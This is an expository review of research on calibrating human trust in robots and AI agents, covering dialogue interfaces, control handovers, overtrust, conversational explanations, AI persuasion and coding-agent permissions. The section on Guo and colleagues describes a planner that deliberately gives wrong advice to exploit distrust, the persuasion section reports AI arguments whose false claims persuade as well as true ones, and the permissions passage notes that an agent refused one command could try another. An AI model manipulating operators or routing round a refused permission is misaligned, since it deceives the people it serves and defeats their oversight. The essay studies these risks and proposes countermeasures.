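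One prototype works like a group chat. The supervisor can ask a robot for its status or give it a goal, such as inspecting the north tower, and leave the details to the robot. An assistant called MIRIAM also answers questions about an underwater vehicle's behaviour. If the supervisor asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards, which might otherwise look like a fault, MIRIAM replies that the vehicle needs a GPS fix. Hastie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which MIRIAM, together with a graphical display, improved operators' situation awareness.

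They also planned an interface closer to negotiation, in which the supervisor could choose between plans, change a plan, approve only part of it or redefine the goal. Approving part of a plan would be useful in the stairwell, where the operator might agree to the first flight and decide on the second later.

Their own experiment tested a simpler variable, how much the supervisor decides. In a Wizard of Oz study, 25 people worked with a robot assistant to handle an emergency on a simulated rig within three minutes. Each person did this twice. In the high-control version, the assistant asked which robot to send and carried out the participant's choice. In the low-control version, it proposed a robot and asked for approval.

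Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire after each version, and their answers did not differ significantly between the two. The order of the versions made a difference on one item, which asked how often they expected the assistant to make errors. The median answer was 10% of the time among people who started with low control and 20% among those who started with high control. Hastie and colleagues infer that handing over control at first leads to higher trust.

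This is weak evidence. If order had no effect and the 14 items were independent, there would still be about a 50% chance of at least one significant result. The reported test statistic is also too large for 25 ratings, so the analysis probably counted each person's two answers as separate observations. And the article does not give the assistant's actual error rate, so readers cannot tell whether 10% or 20% was more accurate.

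The group later asked whether the assistant should have a face. In their experiment *Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023), included in the 2025 collection *Dialogue with robots*, participants managed drones and wheeled robots during a fire on a simulated platform. The assistant spoke through either a robot head with moving eyes or an ordinary smart speaker. Both used the same voice, and a hidden experimenter guided the dialogue in the same way.

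Participants looked at the head longer than at the speaker. Robb and colleagues report better engagement and performance with the head, but say only that people "potentially" trusted it more. A few participants found the face unsettling or distracting. The performance gain is a reason to consider using a face, but a face, like Robonaut's spacesuit, is not evidence that a system is competent.

### Giving orders to ScoutBot

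*ScoutBot* (Lukin, Gervits and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for exploring a building with a small wheeled robot. The operator speaks freely, and the robot replies in text. The screen also shows the robot's latest photograph and a map that the robot extends as it moves. This interface suits rescue work, where the connection may be too poor for live video.

The operator can tell ScoutBot to move, request photographs and ask what it sees, a question ScoutBot answers with a photograph. If the operator says "move forward" without giving a distance, ScoutBot asks for one, then confirms that it is moving and reports when it has finished. It needs the distance in advance because a delayed "stop" could arrive after it has gone too far. For the same reason, an operator with a poor connection should agree with the stairwell robot beforehand that it will halt at the landing.

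The researchers trained ScoutBot on 1,500 pairs of commands and replies from Wizard of Oz experiments. Its language classifier correctly interpreted 86% of new commands. If errors were independent, it would interpret five commands in a row correctly only about 47% of the time (0.86⁵). Confirmations can catch some of these errors, but ScoutBot's are short. "Moving…" lets the operator notice that the robot should have been turning, but not that it misinterpreted "two feet" as "ten feet".

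Lukin and colleagues report no user trial of the automated system, so its effect on trust is unknown. At that stage it also couldn't avoid obstacles or go to a landmark such as a chair. ScoutBot can establish what the operator wants but can't object to it. Lukin and colleagues mention negotiation only as a topic for future research, for incomplete or impossible requests.

### Checking that the robot has understood

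A robot can confirm an instruction in words and still have the wrong place in mind. Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, studied this with 30 people and a robot that had to stay out of part of a room. They tested three ways to mark the forbidden zone, each with a matching way for the robot to show that it had understood:

- *Physical:* the person puts down four plastic cones, and the robot drives around the room, avoiding the zone.
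- *Augmented reality:* the person places four virtual cones on a phone's view of the room, and a virtual fence appears there.
- *Map:* the person clicks four points on a map, and the zone turns red.

Each person used all three methods in different tasks, with either the matching feedback or none. They could combine any method with any feedback only in a final task, so the experiment did not test every combination.

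After each task, participants rated how sure they were that the robot would recognise and avoid the zone. The researchers also watched where participants put fragile objects, since someone who puts one near the edge of the zone presumably trusts the robot to stay out. The measure seems to work, because participants put durable objects on the table near the edge about half the time, but fragile ones only about a quarter.

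| Method | Rated trust without feedback (1–5) | Rated trust with feedback | Effect of feedback on 11 measures of behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | 4.1 | 4.5 | Less trust on six, more on one |
| Augmented reality | 4.2 | 4.3 | More trust on five, less on two |
| Map | 4.4 | 4.1 | Less trust on six, more on three |

People who watched the robot drive around the zone gave it higher ratings but tended to be more careful with the breakable objects. Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that people expect too much of robots and unconsciously lower their expectations when they see one move. The comparisons often involve only five people on each side, and few of the differences are significant. The experiment also did not measure how close the robot would have come to the objects, so it is unclear whether the extra caution was justified.

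Participants' preferences were clearer. 60% preferred to mark the zone in augmented reality, and 73% preferred the driving robot as feedback. In the final task, 40% chose to mark the zone in augmented reality and then watch the robot drive, which was the most popular combination.

It makes sense to check an instruction through a different channel from the one used to give it. Suppose a person clicks on a map to mark an area the robot must not enter, but the map is 20 centimetres out of line with the real floor. Seeing the right area turn red confirms only that the computer recorded the clicks, and the robot will still enter the zone. If the person watches the robot drive past the real objects, they can see the error.

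The operator in the stairwell could check an agreement in the same way. After telling the robot to halt at each landing, they could send it down a single flight and see where it stops. This tests the robot's understanding of "landing", its map and its brakes together, though only on that flight.

### When either side can take control

Some agreements let the robot change its own level of autonomy. Under mixed-initiative control, the human and the robot can each switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) compared this with a version in which only the human could switch.

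Twenty people, ten with each version, drove a simulated robot through a disaster site and back five times. In each run, they had to compare pictures of rotated objects for 30 seconds, which distracted them from driving. At another point, noise in the laser scanner made the robot's own navigation worse for 30 seconds. It helped to give the robot control during the distraction and the person control during the noise.

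The robot decided when to switch levels of autonomy by comparing its current speed with the speed an expert planner would need to reach the goal. A large, lasting gap suggested that whoever was in control was struggling. After each switch, the operator heard an aircraft autopilot-disconnect alarm, then a voice naming the new level, and saw a notice on the screen.

| Average rating (1–5) | First run | Fifth run |
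| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the robot, either could switch | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Trust in the robot, only the human could switch | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Shared understanding, either could switch | 4.15 | 4.80 |
| Shared understanding, only the human could switch | 4.25 | 4.70 |

Trust increased by similar amounts in both groups, though the increases were significant only under mixed-initiative control. Average trust across all five runs did not differ significantly between the groups. The study therefore gives little reason to think that sharing the initiative caused trust to grow, since people may have just become used to the robot.

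Under mixed-initiative control, people who felt that they and the robot understood each other switched less often and finished sooner. Understanding the robot may have helped them drive, or they may have felt that they understood it because the run went smoothly.

The alerts named the new level of autonomy but gave no reason for the change, and Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that they made no special effort to make the robot transparent. In the stairwell, an unexplained change could lead to a dispute over control. An operator who stops to study a crack makes no progress towards the landing, just like one who is struggling, so a robot with this rule might take over and walk onto the step the operator was examining. The work agreement could let the operator declare a deliberate stop, and require the robot to give its reason and wait a few seconds before taking control.

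In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) gave operators indicators that summarised conditions around the robot during a mock disaster response. The results suggest that the indicators reduced perceived workload and helped operators switch the level of autonomy faster when necessary. A summary such as "unstable floor ahead" could save time for an operator returning from another task, who would otherwise have to work this out from raw video.

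### Lessons from the cockpit

Interruptions are harder to design when the operator has only seconds to react. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a company presentation at a US defence industry conference, describes displays for a pilot whose aircraft is flying itself in a dogfight. The pilot can take control at any time but is busy with other work. Taylor's team built a virtual reality version with three cues in the pilot's headset:

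- an indicator of whether the aircraft is in an offensive, neutral or defensive position, and which way this is changing
- an estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds
- a warning of the direction and force of the next turn, which the system also speaks if the force will be high

Pilots found the first cue useful, and some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. This fits Okamura and Yamada's finding that a signal works when it appears only as needed. The chance of winning was hard to calculate and would be useful only if reliable. Taylor gives no figures from the trials, so these are early impressions.

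He also warns that the display can lower trust even when the autonomous system performs well. The software reassesses the situation several times a second, faster than a pilot can follow, so the display has to change more slowly.

Smoothing the confidence figure that a robot displays makes it easier to read but delays warnings. Suppose a robot in a stairwell recalculates its chance of success ten times a second, and each update to the display combines 2% of the new figure with 98% of the one already on the screen. Readings that jump between 0.64 and 0.76 then appear as a steady 0.70, instead of crossing the operator's threshold of 0.68 several times a second. But if the robot reaches wet steps and its chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the display takes four seconds to drop below 0.68. A robot that takes four seconds to climb or descend each step will have taken another step by then.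 The robot should therefore smooth the figure on the screen but halt as soon as it detects a large, sudden change.

Recent interface research also favours adjusting how much the operator sees. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) argues that people who know a task well can often tell what a robot will do from its movements alone, so transparency should match what they already understand. In factories, researchers have used eye and head tracking to estimate that understanding.

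*Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026) compared home robots that hid what they were doing with robots that reported it in real time. Full reporting improved how people perceived the robots. It required more interaction but did not make the tasks less efficient overall. The study did not measure workload or test any intermediate level of reporting. It proposes that future robots adjust their reports to the importance of the task, the likelihood of failure and the user's attention. An operator used to such a robot could take its silence to mean that all is well, so the robot would also need to show that the connection is still working.

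### Speech, text and graphics

None of these experiments compares speech, text and graphics in the same negotiation, so the comparison below is partly inferred from how each interface works.

| Need | Speech | Text | Graphics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking why | Quick, and leaves the hands free, but the operator may forget the answer | Slower to type, but the operator can reread the answer | Can point to the cause, but can't answer an unexpected question |
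| Keeping a record of terms | Poor without a transcript | Good, if it includes both sides | Shows the current terms, but rarely who agreed to them |
| Showing a boundary | Poor, because "near the landing" is vague | Precise only with measurements | Good, if the map matches the real place |
| Interrupting in time | Good, even when the operator is looking away | Easy to miss | Good only when the operator is looking |

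Designers can combine these interfaces, as Chiou and colleagues did with their alerts. On the stairs, the operator and robot could discuss the descent aloud while the interface drew the agreed stopping points over a picture of the steps. It would also write out the terms: halt at each landing, send a picture, and wait for clearance. The operator would confirm the written version because a misheard word is easier to notice in text.

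The record has to include what each party agreed to do. ScoutBot's chat log shows only the robot's messages, so it would contain the robot's promise to halt but not the operator's promise to check the pictures. Azhar and Sklar's robot keeps a store of commitments for each party, which an interface could display as two columns.

Spoken interruptions also have to be short. At about 150 words a minute, a 20-word explanation takes eight seconds, long enough for the robot to take two steps. The robot should halt first, say "stopped, cracked step", and show the picture. The operator can then ask for the rest while the robot stands still.

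## Does conversation make trust more accurate, or only higher?

An operator can hear a robot's warning, read the agreed terms and still send it down the wrong staircase. To find out whether conversation makes trust more accurate, researchers have to record when operators relied on the robot and whether that reliance was justified each time. Many experiments instead measure how people felt about the robot afterwards, which is easier.

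### Four outcomes to count

Suppose an operator is deciding whether to send a robot down each of 100 staircases. The robot would get down 60 safely and fall on the other 40, but the operator does not know which. The table gives invented results for a silent robot and for one that talks with the operator.

| What the robot would do | What the operator does | Silent robot | Talking robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
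| Succeed | Sends it | 45 | 54 |
| Succeed | Drives it by remote control | 15 | 6 |
| Fall | Sends it | 10 | 26 |
| Fall | Drives it by remote control | 30 | 14 |

The operator sends the talking robot 80 times instead of 55, and a questionnaire would probably also show a rise in trust. But correct decisions fall from 75 to 68. With the values used for the damaged stairwell (10 for a success, −15 for a failure and 2 for remote control), the total value falls from 390 to 190.

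Conversation made the operator rely on the robot more often, both when it would succeed and when it would fail. The operator relied on the silent robot in 75% of the cases where it would succeed and 25% of those where it would fail. With the talking robot, those figures rose to 90% and 65%. The gap between them halved, from 50 percentage points to 25. If it closed completely, the operator's choices would no longer depend on whether the robot would fail.

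These counts have a weakness, because people sometimes agree with good advice only because they had already reached the same answer. Many experiments therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the machine's advice and let them change their minds. Researchers can then calculate two measures:

- *Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR):* of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
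- *Relative positive self-reliance (RSR):* of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Good calibration requires high scores on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse.

### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a 2016 study by a Georgia Tech team led by Paul Robinette, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. Each participant first interacted with the robot in an ordinary task. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the participant chose whether to follow the robot's instructions.

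Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people followed a robot even after it had proved unreliable, and some even after hearing that it had broken down. Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the team had expected some people, but not all, to trust the robot.

The experiment recorded what people did, so it is stronger evidence of overtrust than a high trust rating would be. People followed a robot that had failed minutes earlier as readily as one that had not, so their choices had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's sense. But participants in a staged fire may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper by the same research group, says researchers could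 still only speculate about how attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and the robot's human likeness affected people's decisions.

People followed the robot without discussing anything with it. A conversation might have helped if they had asked why it went in circles earlier and received an honest answer, but it might also have given them another reason to follow.

### A dashboard or a chat

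*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, is the most direct test of conversation. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They saw 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and made a first decision. They then saw an AI system's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and made a final decision.

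The five groups differed in how they could examine the advice:

- The control group saw only the advice.
- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation, including the most influential facts and the smallest change that would reverse the advice.
- A third group got the same explanations from a chat program by clicking on questions.
- A fourth group used a similar chat that also compared the explanations with the three facts the participant had named as most important.
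- A fifth group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and put it into words.

He and colleagues report how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI and how often they were correct. Since there were only two possible answers, these figures also give the share of right and wrong advice that people accepted. In the GPT-4 group, agreement was 0.89 and accuracy 0.63. If a is the share of right advice accepted and b the share of wrong advice accepted,

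0.7a + 0.3b = 0.89

0.7a + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.63

which gives a = 0.87 and b = 0.93. The first two columns below come from this calculation and are accurate to about two percentage points.

| Interface | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | RAIR | RSR | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 76% | 70% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
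| Chat with set questions | 90% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 85% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 87% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

All the explanations made people accept more advice, and people accepted wrong advice about as readily as right advice, or more readily. Every group with explanations gave up correct first answers significantly more often than the control group. The GPT-4 group kept only about one in nine of its correct first answers, a significantly smaller share than the dashboard group kept.

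One benefit was that people who used the chat with set questions corrected their own mistakes significantly more often than the control group, with a RAIR of 0.60 against 0.35. No other group's improvement on this measure was significant. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Accepting all the advice would have given 70% accuracy, higher than any group's average. The conversations also took longer, with the GPT-4 group averaging 62 minutes and the control group 22.

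The GPT-4 group accepted the most wrong advice, but its trust ratings were, if anything, slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations. According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface produced higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's tests found no significant difference between the two. The GPT-4 group was also significantly worse at identifying which facts had influenced the AI. He and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

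Each participant in the experiment made only ten decisions, so the figures for wrong advice depend on about three applications, which may have been unusually misleading. Comparisons between groups are more reliable because everyone saw the same applications. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans. Newer models may also explain things differently.

Explanations helped much more in Wang and colleagues' experiment with the faulty camera, probably because they changed when the robot was wrong. The loan explanations described how the AI had reached its answer, and such a description can be just as clear and fluent when the answer is wrong. An operator who asks the stairwell robot why it chose a route learns little about whether to trust it unless its reply would be different for a dangerous route.

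It would be unwise to count a second study that appears to confirm the Delft results. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check alerts about cyberattacks on drones. They report that a chat interface led to more agreement with the AI and less self-reliance than a dashboard. But all five test statistics and 13 of the 15 averages in their main table are identical to those of He and colleagues, even though the task was different and the sample much smaller. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a match. Until someone explains it, the evidence that chat is worse than a dashboard comes from one experiment.

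### A friendly robot with nobody behind it

In the loan experiment, people questioned a program about a finished prediction. Working with a talking robot is closer to negotiation, but in many such studies a hidden person controls what the robot says. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a pilot in which software managed the whole conversation, including its mistakes.

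At Laurentian University in Canada, 29 people helped a small robot called Misty investigate the disappearance of another robot. First they had five minutes to identify the culprit among 24 suspects. Only Misty had the information they needed, and it could answer only yes-or-no questions. They then had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from technical logs. Misty did not have the answer to this puzzle but could suggest ways to approach it.

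The robot Misty was responsive with some participants, offering help when they seemed stuck, acknowledging frustration and encouraging them. With the others, it was neutral, giving direct answers and brief check-ins. The main analysis covers 24 people and excludes five whose speech the robot failed to understand in more than 60% of exchanges.

| Measure | Neutral robot | Responsive robot | Significant difference? |
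| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust as experienced during the task (0–100) | 39 | 67 | Yes |
| Trust in the robot's performance (0–100) | 59 | 77 | Yes |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% | No |
| Found the culprit | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 | No (p = 0.10) |

The increase in trust was large, and it may have been partly deserved. The responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges and unhelpful contributions in 2%, compared with 68% and 8% for the neutral robot. People who worked with the responsive robot also did better at finding the culprit, the task in which they most needed its help, but there were so few participants that the difference could be due to chance.

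But the responsive robot also gave encouragement in 36% of exchanges and expressed empathy in 13%, while the neutral robot did neither. Participants' overall trust scores were not significantly related to how well they did. The experiment cannot separate the effects of better help and a warmer manner.

The result is also fragile. When Heron and Lau included all 29 people, the estimated effect on each trust scale dropped to about seven points, and the 95% intervals included zero. The robot's style may have affected whether a conversation broke down, so excluding failed conversations could have exaggerated the benefit. Some participants missed their sessions, and their replacements took the next free slot without a new random assignment.

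Heron and Lau measured attitudes and task performance but not calibration, which a larger study could measure with the same game. Misty sometimes gave wrong answers, such as when it treated "orange hair" as different from the "red hair" in its records. Because participants could cross suspects off on a screen, a researcher could check whether they crossed off the wrong suspects after such an answer, and whether those who worked with the responsive robot questioned doubtful answers more or less often.

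### An agent that refuses to advise

Another way to keep people from relying on bad advice is to give no advice. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) built a conversational agent called CASELy to help students think about emotional and social situations at university. A student writes about a realistic scenario and receives an automatic analysis. The agent then asks open questions, one at a time, based only on what the student wrote. It gives no recommendations or interpretations during this dialogue, and ends the dialogue with a summary in the student's own words.

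Hassan and colleagues describe their test as a pilot randomised controlled study. Three of the four participants used the dialogue and one did not. The three rated their experience of the system at 1.50 on average, and the fourth rated it at 0. With only one person in the control group, the difference could reflect that person's taste.

The study measured user experience and collected comments in interviews. It did not measure reliance or calibration, which would have been hard because the agent gave no advice that could turn out right or wrong. Some comments also fit the conclusions poorly. The researchers cite one student's remark as a sign that CASELy avoids flattery, but the student said that whether or not you think correctly, "he tells you that you think correctly". Another said that using it was like talking to "someone real", which is weak evidence that students kept the system's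 limits in mind.

The idea still deserves a proper test, because a question can make an operator examine their own plan. Before a descent, the robot could ask what would make the operator call it off. If the operator answers "water on the steps", they might then look for water. A study by He and colleagues tested a related idea, a chat about people's own reasons, and found that it improved neither trust nor appropriate reliance over the ordinary chat. A robot that only asks questions also couldn't tell the operator about its worn knee, which the operator could not discover by reflecting.

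### When bad advice earns the higher reward

A robot can also make an operator's trust less accurate on purpose, even if its designers didn't instruct it to deceive. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows how this can happen in a simulation where a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot estimates the danger and advises the person whether to wear protective gear. The person decides, enters the site and finds out whether the advice was right.

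The planner's goal is to lose as little health and time as possible. Guo and colleagues multiply the health lost by 1 and the time taken by 0.2, which gives these costs:

| | Gear on | Gear off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

If the chance of a threat is 0.8, the average loss is 58.8 when wearing the gear and 89.2 when going without. A robot with this information should recommend the gear.

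The robot's recommendations depend on how its designers expect people to behave. Trust is α / (α + β), as in the earlier Beta model, but here it is also the probability that the person follows the robot's advice. Guo and colleagues compare two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow it. In the disuse model, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

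Suppose the robot uses the reverse psychology model and trust is low, at 50/150, or one third. Its two options at this site are then:

| Advice | Chance that the person wears the gear | Average cost | Chance that the advice proves right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wear the gear" | 1/3 | 79.1 | 0.8 |
| "Leave it off" | 2/3 | 68.9 | 0.2 |

The planner chooses the bad advice because it scores about 10 units better. The advice will probably prove wrong, and each error adds 20 to β, so trust would drop to 50/170, or 0.29. The person would then be even more likely to do the opposite next time, which makes the trick work better. Honest advice would probably have raised trust to 60/160, or 0.38, and made the trick less useful.

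In the simulations, this happened even when trust was slightly above one half. In this model, an error lowers trust twice as much as a success raises it, so the planner can reach a useful level of distrust faster than a useful level of trust. Atkinson and Clark feared manipulation by machines whose manner did not match their internal state. Here the machine's goal is to protect the person, but misleading them can still serve that goal.

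Guo and colleagues propose a correction, which they call a trust-seeking reward. At site number k, it is:

mission reward + λ(k), if the robot's advice proves right

mission reward alone, if it proves wrong

The bonus is λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 at the first site and 0.04 at the last. In the example above, good advice at the first site would earn an average bonus of 24.2 and bad advice 6.0. Subtracting these leaves costs of 54.9 and 62.9, so the planner recommends the gear. At the last site the bonus is too small to matter, so bad advice still has the lower cost. In the full simulations, the correction likewise produced honest advice in most situations with several sites to go, but not at the end.

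The correction lowers the reward when trust starts low. In each row below, the robot's sensors are accurate and the simulated person really does the opposite of any advice they reject. Rewards are negative because they count losses, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | Goal | Average mission reward | Final trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | Mission only | −798 | 0.60 |
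| 0.67 | Mission and trust | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Mission and trust | −833 | 0.35 |

When people started with low trust, the team did 65 units worse with the honest planner than with the manipulative one. A designer who looked only at mission results would choose the manipulative planner, which also did better with people who distrusted it. Guo and colleagues expect that people would eventually stop using such a robot, but a 15-site mission is too short to show this.

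No people took part in this study, so it does not establish that operators respond to robots in this way. Under the disuse model, the planner did not manipulate anyone. A robot that steers people using a wrong model of how they respond can harm both their trust and the mission. When the planner expected reverse psychology from low-trust people who actually ignored it, the mission reward was −809, compared with −711 when it had the right model.

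### Out-arguing the experts

Guo's robot could give only one of two recommendations, whereas a language model can keep producing arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, measures how persuasive these arguments can be. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, analysed nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

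The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time for research and could win cash prizes. Compared with a conversation about something else, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at increasing donations to a charity.

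The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than debaters whom the researchers had coached using the AI that beat them.

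The most worrying finding for an operator is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). True and false claims were about equally persuasive. If the same holds on the landing, an operator can't tell from the conversation alone whether the robot's case for descending is sound.

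That is an inference, because none of these conversations was about a machine's own competence. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the study shows what they can do when asked, which may differ from what a robot would do unprompted. An operator can also compare a robot's claims with its record, but knowing more about the topic gave people only modest protection in the study. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

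When the researchers surveyed people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That later drop does little to help an operator who decides within a minute, because the robot will be on the stairs before the effect fades.

### Ways to limit steering

Designers could penalise steering directly. The bonus that Guo and colleagues propose depends on whether the advice was right. This is safer than rewarding a robot for higher trust ratings, which it could raise with encouragement and empathy. But their bonus shrinks over time, so a lasting penalty on inaccurate reports would be better. The penalty could be based on the Brier score, described earlier for language models. Suppose the robot at the threatened site had to state the probability of danger. An honest report of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.52 for a false report of 0.2.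 To cancel the 10 units gained by misleading the person, the penalty would need to be about 28 units per point of Brier score.

Such a penalty works only if the robot's reports can be compared with outcomes. In the search mission, the person finds out whether a threat was present whatever they do. In the stairwell, if the robot reports a 0.2 chance of success and the operator drives instead, nobody learns whether the robot would have succeeded. A robot could therefore exaggerate danger without much risk of discovery, unless the operator sometimes has it attempt the descent in a safe test. A robot can also mislead with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to mention.

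A second approach limits what the robot may argue for and at what length. The work agreement could let it argue freely for stopping, but allow it to support a request for more autonomy only with its log and test results. This rule protects against overtrust but risks some undertrust, because the log may not persuade an operator who underestimates the robot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever decides which positions an AI will argue for gains influence over its users. A manufacturer that earns money from unsupervised descents should therefore not set these limits alone.

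A cap on the number of claims would also make them easier to check. If each claim took 30 seconds to check, an operator would need more than 18 minutes for 37 claims and six minutes for 12. The stairwell robot might have to make only three claims: the knee is worn, the third step is cracked, and robots in this condition succeed half the time. But a cap alone would not make the claims true, and even at human length and speed, the AI in Hackenburg's study was as persuasive as its best human opponents.

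The operator may have no time to check the robot's claims during an emergency, so a third party could do it. Before the robot enters the building, a mechanic could inspect the knee and sign the report, and a testing laboratory could confirm the success rate. During the conversation, a separate program could compare the robot's statements with its sensor log and flag any that don't match. Checking only a sample leaves a good chance of missing false claims. If 4 of 37 claims are false and the checker picks five at random, it will find at least one false claim only 46% of the time.

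The checker also needs its own source of information. A program that uses the same faulty camera as the robot will also report that the step is sound. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open who, if anyone, will ensure that what persuasive AI tells people is true. In the stairwell, a partial solution is for the mechanic to examine the knee without listening to the robot's account of it, and for the operator to ask for the mechanic's report before the conversation starts.

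## How is authority agreed with AI agents that work on computers?

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs for its operator. It can read and change files, run commands and send data over the internet. Similar agents handle email, travel and payments. Their operators assign tasks, answer questions, approve plans and step in when something goes wrong, much as a robot's operator would. But a software agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and the operator has time to discuss only a few of them.

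### Six ways to set terms

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a program's code, and copies may exist both on the operator's computer and on a server that colleagues share. The request doesn't specify which copies the agent may delete. There are six common ways to settle this:

| Method | Who starts it | Does it leave a record? | Does software enforce it? |
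| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction ("local copies only") | Operator | Yes, as text | No |
| Permission setting (always allow, ask or never) | Operator | Yes, in a settings file | Yes |
| Approval prompt ("Run this command?") | Agent | Often only in a log | Yes, the command waits for an answer |
| Clarifying question ("Local or shared?") | Agent | In the conversation | No |
| Proposed plan | Usually the agent | Yes, as text | Only the wait for approval |
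| Interruption | Operator | In the conversation | The stop, but not the new direction |

Permission settings and approval prompts let the operator accept or refuse an action, but don't invite them to offer different terms. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a branch with one command could try another. When an agent asked to delete a file, one interviewee asked it why, the same kind of challenge that Azhar and Sklar's robot could answer.

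Questions, plans and interruptions can amount to negotiation because the operator's reply can change the terms. If the agent proposes deleting 12 branches, the operator can exclude the four that colleagues still use. People seem to treat plans differently from permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Many rejected plans may have been harmless but not quite what the user wanted, which is a good reason to discuss plans before the work starts.

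An approved plan doesn't necessarily bind the agent, since the software may not check later commands against it. The operator can also decide in advance how much to discuss. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a design decision rather than an automatic result of greater capability. Feng and colleagues define its five levels by the user's role: operator (here meaning someone who directs each step), collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

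These levels may be more useful to designers than to operators. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report that participants in a pilot survey found the levels difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced the levels with a scale from close supervision to independent work. A single level is also too coarse for the branches, because the operator might only observe while the agent lists them but want to approve each deletion on the shared server.

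### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening.

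Growing trust may not fully explain the change. Anthropic notes in the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026), that the default settings required approval for every action, so some users may just have taken time to find the setting they preferred. People who disliked working with the agent may also have stopped using it, which would leave the experienced users more trusting as a group. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

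The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that on complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. According to the study's figures listed by Darwin AI, the agent offered a choice of approaches in 35% of its pauses and asked about a vague request in 13%. The most common reason it lists for people's interruptions was to supply missing context (32%). A large part of these exchanges was therefore about what to do and how, which an approval prompt does not cover.

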